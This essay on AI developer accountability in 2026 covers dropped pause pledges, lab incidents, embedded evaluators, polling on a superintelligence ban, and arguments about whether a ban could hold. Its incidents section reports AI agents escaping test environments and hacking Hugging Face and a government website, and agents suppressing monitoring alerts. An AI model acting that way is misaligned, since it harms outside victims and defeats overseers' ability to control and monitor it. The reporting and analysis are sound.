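### The pledge to pause and the pauses

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Few other promises by a developer would have required so great a sacrifice. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

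A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, the others keep going and the least careful ones may end up in front. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The main differences since then were that the models were much more capable and Anthropic had far more to lose by pausing. A commitment that lapses when keeping it requires a large sacrifice is little evidence of what a company would do with a superintelligence, when keeping its word could mean giving up control of the world.

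Both companies nevertheless showed some restraint later in the year, even though it delayed their work. OpenAI said in August that it had halted part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

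These decisions count in the companies' favour, because they cost real money in a market where rivals are only months apart, and no law required them. But they lasted weeks, and several followed incidents that had already alarmed governments and customers. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while METR was inside Anthropic, finding that the company's development had roughly doubled in speed.

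The February change and the pauses are consistent if both companies want to decide case by case, stopping when they judge the danger high enough but not committing to it in advance. This may seem sensible to people who trust the companies' judgement, but it gives no assurance to anyone else. Whoever held a superhuman AI would have the same discretion, and others would have nobody to appeal to.

### Incidents and disclosure

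In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state claims that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out.

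OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests in secure environments with constant monitoring. California calls those assurances misleading and says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

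OpenAI has a point about other labs, since Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's models also escaped supposedly sealed tests and got into outside organisations' systems. Neither company seems to have intended this. These failures of competence and caution are weak evidence about whether either company would deliberately abuse its power, but better evidence about whether a holder of superhuman AI would reliably know what its own AI was doing.

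A company's disclosures reveal more about its honesty, since it chooses when to make them. OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes that disclosure as part of a wave of admissions set off by the Hugging Face revelations. Delay mostly harms the victim, because a government can't fix the vulnerability or warn its citizens until it knows about the breach, while the developer avoids bad publicity for as long as it stays silent. Victims can easily fail to notice an attack, and then it will become known only if the developer chooses to disclose it or an informant reports it.

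Disclosure can also expose a company to legal risk. In October OpenAI reported that some agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and in November it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cited both against OpenAI in the lawsuit. If disclosure mainly gives prosecutors evidence, companies will learn to look less closely or say less. To reverse this, penalties for concealment would have to be larger than penalties for the incidents themselves.

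### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to an opinion column by Sharma and Monalisa, he accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly and said the whole industry was "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so he had little to gain by exaggerating. He may still be wrong about the danger, but some researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly shared part of his concern.

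In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety research could catch up. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, coordinating the pace across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps alone. The evaluators would have "employee-like access", check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

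Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed the slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia sells AI chips, so it would lose business if developers slowed down.

Anthropic's promises to investors are harder to reconcile with the essay. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. The two documents aren't strictly contradictory, since a company can sincerely want an industry-wide slowdown and keep competing until there is one. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them will slow down.

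On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. According to the report, nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

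### What became of the evaluators

By mid-October Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, so Anthropic appears to have accepted less control than it wanted.

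Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays for the work and that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic itself writes that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they examine. An Accenture team that found a serious problem would put its employer's business at risk.

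OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, the day California sued it. The terms vary a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such a study |
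| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests of alignment | Six weeks, with material and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Most critics compare this with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the internal messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the members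 of the assessors' teams.

I think Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a fairer view of the programme than those who dismiss it.

He welcomes credible partners doing useful work that no law required, but says it falls short of what Altman pledged. The contracts do give Apollo one valuable right, which is to tell the public what OpenAI prevented it from checking. If an employee tells Apollo something that OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can't publish it without independent proof, but it can report the refusal.

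Employees may be reluctant to tell assessors anything. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may become more cautious either way. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak.

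Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many friends at the companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR admits the social ties. It takes no payment from developers but accepts free use of their models. Gyges's point about authority makes Amodei's comparison with banking weak, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

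METR has no power to stop a company that gives it access, but it can still publish embarrassing findings, as it did about Anthropic. Two weeks before Anthropic went public, METR stated that the company's August risk report had understated how fast its research was accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This work was separate from the embedded programme. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, partly, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, to avoid giving others a "roadmap" for going faster.

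### What Amodei and Altman say about control

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. In February he was asked about letting elected governments help write the principles that guide Claude, and he said he wouldn't do it yet because legislatures are too slow. He later suggested joint governance by several democracies, which he said would take years.

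Obsolete replies that this timetable doesn't work, because Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. Governments would then take charge after the most important decisions had been made. Obsolete also argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all, and that nobody voted for Amodei to make that decision. Amodei can answer that others would build it anyway if he stopped. That may justify building it himself, but it doesn't give him a mandate to govern the result.

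Altman worries more openly about a few people using safety as a reason to take control. He said in an interview that people frightened by AI may want to trade away "a lot of liberty for safety" (Wheatley, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026). He wants control of the future to be widely shared. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads and seat belts while still letting people drive (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

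His warning is fair and applies to some proposals for global surveillance. But wide access to a product doesn't give its users control of the company that makes it. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, and its customers can't decide what it trains next or who uses it first. Sharma and Monalisa make a similar point about both companies. Citizens can vote out a government, but they can't see what happens inside a frontier developer and have little influence over it.

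The two men's positions also suit their businesses. Rules that slow everyone down would help a company that is ahead, and wide distribution would help one with hundreds of millions of users. Both men may be sincere, but their positions suit their companies, so neither has yet had to choose between his principles on control and his company's interests.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 they gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta each got a D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI as capable as people.

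The index is useful for comparing developers, and its low marks on existential safety are hard to attribute to the institute's politics, because the companies themselves admit that the problem is unsolved. But the experts rely largely on published policies and what companies tell them, so a developer can improve its grade by writing a better policy. For example, Anthropic's pledge to pause would have counted in its favor in any such index until Anthropic dropped it.

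### What conduct under pressure can show

The main promises and their tests were:

| Promise | What tested it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI would work free of any need for profit (2015) | The cost of compute | It created a for-profit arm in 2019 and removed the profit caps in 2025 |
| OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive | The dismissal of Altman in 2023 | He returned in five days and most of those directors left |
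| Anthropic would pause if safeguards fell behind (2023) | Faster progress and close rivals | It dropped the pledge in February 2026 |
| OpenAI would test dangerous models securely | The Hugging Face attack in 2026 | Agents escaped, and the victim told OpenAI |
| Anthropic would give evaluators employee-like access (2026) | Negotiations over secrets | METR got most of it; others got less |
| OpenAI would match that access (2026) | The same | It offered narrower access |
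| Anthropic's trust would check its leaders | No known dispute | Untested |

Most of the promises that failed were ones a company could change by itself once they became hard to keep. Companies have done better when keeping a promise required a moderate sacrifice and outsiders were watching, as with the pauses and METR's access.

Kept promises and broken ones are not equally informative. Suppose someone gives a developer a probability *t* of being trustworthy. A trustworthy developer would keep a certain promise with probability *a*, and an untrustworthy one with probability *b*. If the developer keeps it, the probability that it is trustworthy becomes

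$$t' = \frac{at}{at + b(1-t)}$$

An untrustworthy company will usually keep a promise that is easy to keep if customers and courts are watching. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of being trustworthy, and that a trustworthy company would keep such a promise 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 80% of the time. Keeping the promise raises the chance that the company is trustworthy only to 54%, while breaking it lowers the chance to 20%. If the promise is harder to keep, so that a trustworthy company would keep it 80% of the time and an untrustworthy one 30% of the time, keeping it raises the chance from 50% to 73%. These inputs are invented, but they show why a six-week delay in training is better evidence of trustworthiness than a signature on a voluntary accord.

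Competition complicates any inference from developers' present conduct, because it makes them behave worse in some ways and better in others. Both companies say that rivals prevent them from slowing down. If this is true, a developer with a secure lead might test its models more patiently than any developer does now. But rivals also give customers and employees somewhere else to go, which is part of what keeps a chief executive from abusing them. Judging developers by their present conduct may therefore overstate how reckless they would be about accidents and understate how likely they would be to abuse power.

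Altman and Amodei know that journalists, prosecutors and their own staff will examine what they do, but that scrutiny would not restrain someone whose AI had made those people powerless. The founders' 2017 emails come closest to showing how such leaders behave when no one is watching, but even then each founder needed the others.

A leader could provide stronger evidence of trustworthiness by accepting limits that would still bind their company after it won the race. One such limit would be giving evaluators a legal right to stay, so that the company couldn't send them away when they became inconvenient. Amodei is among the industry's most prominent advocates of regulation, and how hard Anthropic works for a specific law that would make it lose its lead will reveal more about him than another voluntary pledge would.

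## Surveys on trust in developers and support for a ban

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 45% of adults have no trust at all in these leaders, 29% answered "not so much", and only 3% have a lot. Quinnipiac published this on 30 September, after the Hugging Face attack, but people were already suspicious. In a Tavern Research poll of 2,257 likely voters, released in December 2025, only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. The sponsor, Demand Progress, was campaigning to protect state AI laws at the time.

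People might distrust executives because they expect carelessness or abuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A March 2025 YouGov poll cited in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found 74% concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies and 37% concerned that it could end the human race. The public therefore seems to worry about the people who control AI at least as much as about AI escaping control. However, the humans in Quinnipiac's question could be criminals or foreign governments as well as executives.

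### Whom people would rather trust

The most detailed survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The public affairs firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Respondents' top three choices for who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. People who scored badly on a quiz about what AI can already do put the companies first, and the companies also did better among the minority who were happy for development to continue as it is. For guidance on AI safety, people most trusted university researchers and international bodies, but one in five trusted nobody.

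This is a problem for a ban, because enforcing one would mean searching data centres and fining companies, which governments can do but scientific organisations can't. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. There is less evidence about the military. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 61% called military surveillance and automated weapons a good reason not to develop AI that matches human experts.

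Abroad, no single power is an obvious choice to enforce a ban. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. In several of them, including Malaysia and Pakistan, people trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI responsibly (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). In a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, however, China trailed on trust, although most people saw it as ahead of the United States in AI capability (Constantin, *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, 2026). The pollsters surveyed different sets of countries, which may explain much of the difference.

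### Opinion in China and Russia

The Slovenian report *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?* cites an Ipsos survey from early 2026 in which 83% of Chinese respondents were excited about AI products and services, against 33% of Americans. It also cites an Edelman survey in which 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their own government to do the right thing, against 39% of Americans. An analyst quoted in the report thinks Chinese people strongly believe that their government would step in if AI went seriously wrong. That belief would give them less reason to want a ban.

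These questions concern everyday products and government in general, so they are weak evidence about what Chinese people think of superintelligence. The enthusiasm may also be misleading. In *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, Qian traces it to the late 1990s, when more than 24 million Chinese workers lost jobs in the state sector and people learned that adapting was the only permissible response. If Qian is right, workers who fear AI may still tell pollsters that they are optimistic.

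In Russia, the pollster Russian Field surveyed 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026 and asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) gives figures that add up to 59% for justified and 31% for exaggerated. Older Russians were more worried than younger ones, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more worried than those over 60.

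### The finding that 64% oppose superintelligence for now

The best-known result on a ban comes from the same Bryson Gillette survey, in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe and controllable. The survey described superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The pollster's report summarises the answers but doesn't print the full question.

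In a separate question, 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37% must therefore have supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards, or they may have agreed with any cautious proposal the pollster offered.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He was presumably relying on the finding that only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. But the other 95% included about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes, and others who were undecided.

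Among respondents with high scores on the quiz, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This suggests that opposition isn't mainly due to ignorance, but the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who already thought AI was dangerous would have scored higher. Respondents who called themselves advanced or expert users were more open to letting the companies proceed.

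### How the question changes the answer

In two polls from September 2026, support for halting AI development varied with the wording of the question. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do. In that poll, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% said they should slow down.

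The likely voters could only accept or reject the bill, and someone who wants a slowdown may well prefer a pause to nothing. If the two samples held similar views, more than half of the bill's supporters would have chosen something milder than a stop, given the option. Some of them could also consistently want to ban superintelligence but only slow other AI. CBS and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in the same month, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely.

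Bryson Gillette polled again at the end of September 2026, surveying 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. This doesn't show that opposition fell from 64%, because the question and the people surveyed were both different. The 58% is also nearly twice the 30% who had chosen "never" a year earlier, probably because many people who oppose superintelligence would accept it if someone showed it was safe.

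| Pollster and date | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2023 | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Several conditions for developing superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once confirmed safe |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause and a permanent ban | 68% support |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of AI | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
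| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* describes the oldest of these surveys, a poll of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. Most respondents were against superintelligence well before the incidents of 2026.

Fear of extinction also varies with how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll a few weeks later, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The share of people who are seriously worried is therefore probably similar in the two polls.

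Campaigners and researchers sometimes use such fears as evidence of support for a ban. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64% figure. That poll, from 2023, found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. People can believe this and still want companies to build superintelligence carefully.

### What people worry about most

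Extinction is far from Americans' most common worry about AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions. AP-NORC respondents considered protecting workers about as important as keeping AI under human control. A politician could therefore satisfy much of the public's demand for action with laws on jobs and hacking that don't address superintelligence.

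Competition with China could weaken support for a ban, but the polls differ on how much people care. In the CBS poll, most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of respondents called competing with China highly important, well below the share who said the same about human control.

These comparisons are all between concerns about AI. Someone who wants a ban may still care more about prices or healthcare when choosing a candidate, in which case a legislator can ignore their view on AI with little risk of losing their vote.

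### People who signed

Petitions are a different kind of evidence, because signers choose themselves and people who disagree don't get counted.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably". The statement sets no deadline or compute limit, names no enforcer, and does not specify how much public support would be enough.

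The signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but they may not all have meant the same thing by it. A signer writing in Asia Times called it a demand for a global ban, not a temporary pause. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), Zvi thought that any reasonable version would have little effect on AI development for the next few years, because it would forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. His version might forbid more now that AI does a good deal of the research at frontier developers.

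In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signers want the means to slow down in case it becomes necessary, and they argue that no company or country can do it alone.

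Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* says that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter. An early copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,134 signers, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Because nearly half worked at Anthropic, the letter is much better evidence of opinion there than at Google. The signers included Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic about six weeks later.

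The letter carries weight mainly because the signers know the technology and many would lose money in a slowdown. But an employee whose chief executive had signed risked little by signing too, and the request did not commit any company to act. Even so, 267 people on the early list signed anonymously.

### What public support can do for a ban

If most people object to superintelligence, a legislature that bans it has a much better claim to act for the public than a company that builds it. But this majority depends on the 34% who wanted scientists to agree first that superintelligence was safe. If scientists did agree, those people could change sides, leaving only the 30% who said "never".

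Public opinion also affects whether a ban could pass. The Data for Progress poll found support among 63% of Republican voters and 72% of Democrats, so a politician in either party could back the bill without defying most of their own voters. But Congress had passed no federal AI law by the end of October, according to Mousicos. Support might also shrink once people noticed a ban's drawbacks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% still wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But people who already think AI is moving too fast give up little by accepting slower development, and their support would be harder to keep if a ban meant losing a job or a medical treatment.

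Polls cannot show whether a ban would work. Americans seem doubtful, since 67% of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI and only 23% expected technical obstacles or the government to prevent it. Roussel and colleagues accept from the polls that a moratorium is widely desired, but note that most critics doubt its feasibility, because each country may gain by continuing while the others stop. American voters could press Congress to restrain American companies, but they have no such influence over Chinese companies.

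## Arguments and game models on whether a ban could hold

Much of the modern debate about giving up a dangerous technology goes back to an essay in Wired (2000) by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) because all three might produce things that copy themselves and spread. He expected computers powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030. The only realistic response he saw was "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and even on seeking certain kinds of knowledge.

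Joy didn't think people could rely on defences instead. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed protecting the natural world with a kind of immune system made of tiny machines, but Joy replied that it might attack what it was meant to protect. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons, but recognised that his own proposal would be harder to enforce. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies all over the world would develop these technologies for profit. Joy thought enforcement was possible but difficult, because inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses on an unprecedented scale and people would resist the loss of privacy.

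The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to the dangers and took them just as seriously, but in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he rejected giving up whole fields of research. He argued that this would deny new treatments to people with cancer and be "economic suicide" for any country that tried it. It would also drive the work underground and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people as the only experts. Kurzweil preferred much narrower limits. For instance, engineers could continue with nanotechnology but agree never to build machines that can copy themselves in nature.

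Kurzweil pointed out that computer viruses had done far less harm than people feared, because defences improved along with the viruses. His example is reassuring only about dangers that society can survive and learn from. Kurzweil later accepted that narrow limits might not be enough for machines as intelligent as people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was more pessimistic about bans than either of them. Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. One team can carry out a local strategy, such as building a safe AI before anyone builds an unsafe one. A majoritarian strategy, such as a law that most researchers obey, works as long as the few who break it can't do global damage. A unanimous strategy fails if anyone defects. Yudkowsky thought that halting a technology usually required unanimous cooperation, which he considered impossible,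 and he concentrated on making the first superhuman AI safe.

Most others who wrote about relinquishment in those years also rejected it, mainly because no society had permanently given up a technology with so many uses. They discussed milder measures, such as boards that would review risky AI research as universities review experiments on people. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a similar prohibition, but one that requires scientists to agree before it can end rather than before it starts.

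Yudkowsky's argument depends on how many people could build a superintelligence. If building one takes only a clever idea and an ordinary computer, a ban needs everyone's cooperation, but if it takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, a ban needs only the cooperation of the few governments and companies that have them. The second case fits AI in 2026 much better, although that could change as methods improve.

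The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, now wants governments to be able to halt AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) proposes starting with an "off switch", the ability to monitor frontier AI and enforce restrictions on it. Countries could build it before agreeing that a halt was necessary, and might use it after an AI disaster that they all took as a warning. MIRI thinks hardly anyone would object to being able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. But people may well object to the monitoring, and they would argue over who controlled the switch. It would also have to cover every country with enough chips to develop frontier AI, so countries would need to do much of the diplomacy that a ban requires before building the switch.

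### Who would obey a ban

A ban might stop only those willing to obey it and leave superintelligence to the least scrupulous. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because of a similar worry. A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that stopping alone would hand China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that he pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

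This argument is strong against a ban in one country but much weaker against a ban that China joins. It would then apply only to countries that cheat or stay outside the ban. These countries would probably progress more slowly than they do now, because they could no longer learn from American products and published research. But a cheating country might need to succeed only once, so a ban that most countries obeyed could still fail.

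In his related worry about underground research, Kurzweil was thinking partly of genetically engineered germs, which a college laboratory might soon be able to make. By contrast, a secret AI project at today's scale would have to hide a great deal of hardware and electricity use, recruit experts who kept quiet, and fund itself without selling a product. Few criminals could manage this, but a government could, so the main underground threat is likely to be a secret state project. Such a project would be easier to look for than thousands of small laboratories but much harder to punish.

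### Definitions and stored-up hardware

Defining what a ban prohibits is also difficult. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that nobody had managed to draw a clear line between specialised AI and AI with general abilities. Joy had similarly argued that inspection gets harder as forbidden work looks more like legitimate work.

Laws often avoid this problem by regulating something easier to measure. Speed limits prevent accidents without defining dangerous driving, though they catch some safe drivers and miss some dangerous ones. A limit on compute could work the same way. But developers would cluster just below the limit, and one might find a way to build something very dangerous without exceeding it. A single mistake could do far more harm than one on the road, so legislators would have to revise the limit often and keep it low, which would prohibit more harmless work.

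A ban on training could also make later progress more sudden. If chip makers kept producing during the ban, whoever trained the first model afterwards could use all the accumulated hardware at once. If the available compute doubled every year of a five-year ban, the first developer to resume would have 32 times as much as before, and might skip several generations of models that researchers would otherwise have studied one by one. Someone who broke the ban in its fifth year could make the same jump.

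How serious this is depends on what happens to the chip industry. Companies buy chips partly to train larger models, so they would presumably buy fewer if training those models were illegal. If compute grew by 20% a year instead of doubling, it would be only 2.5 times as large after five years. Governments could also limit chips directly. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that advanced chips come from a small number of expensive factories, which are easy to find and regulate. A government could also lift the ban gradually. If the legal limit doubled every six months, developers would take two and a half years to use the 32-fold increase. None of this would help if the ban collapsed during a crisis, because nobody could then insist on small steps.

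### The cost of delay

The benefits a ban would forgo are harder to dismiss, because some people would die waiting for them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In its simplest model, building superintelligence raises the average life expectancy of people now alive even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%.

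Suppose, for example, that people would live for another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 years with it. If building superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing everyone, it gives them an expected (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 whenever *p* is below about 97%. The calculation leaves out a lot, including the possibility that an extra century matters less to someone who already has ten centuries to live.

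It also compares building superintelligence with never having it. Most proposed bans would end once certain conditions were met, so it is more useful to compare building now with building later. This comparison is much kinder to caution. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If *m* is this death rate, a year's delay improves the average prospects of people now alive when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly

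$$m(1-p)$$

If the risk starts at 20%, a ban would need to lower it by only about 0.6 percentage points a year, which would bring it to about 14% after ten years. The ban could easily fail to do this if safety researchers had no powerful systems to study, or if people used the ten years for something else. But someone who expects safety research to make steady progress can accept all of Bostrom's reasoning about mortality and still support a fairly long pause.

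Bostrom takes account of safety progress and, under many assumptions, recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Researchers would presumably learn most at that stage because they would have the actual system to study. But a developer would also have the most to lose then by stopping while a rival a few months behind kept going.

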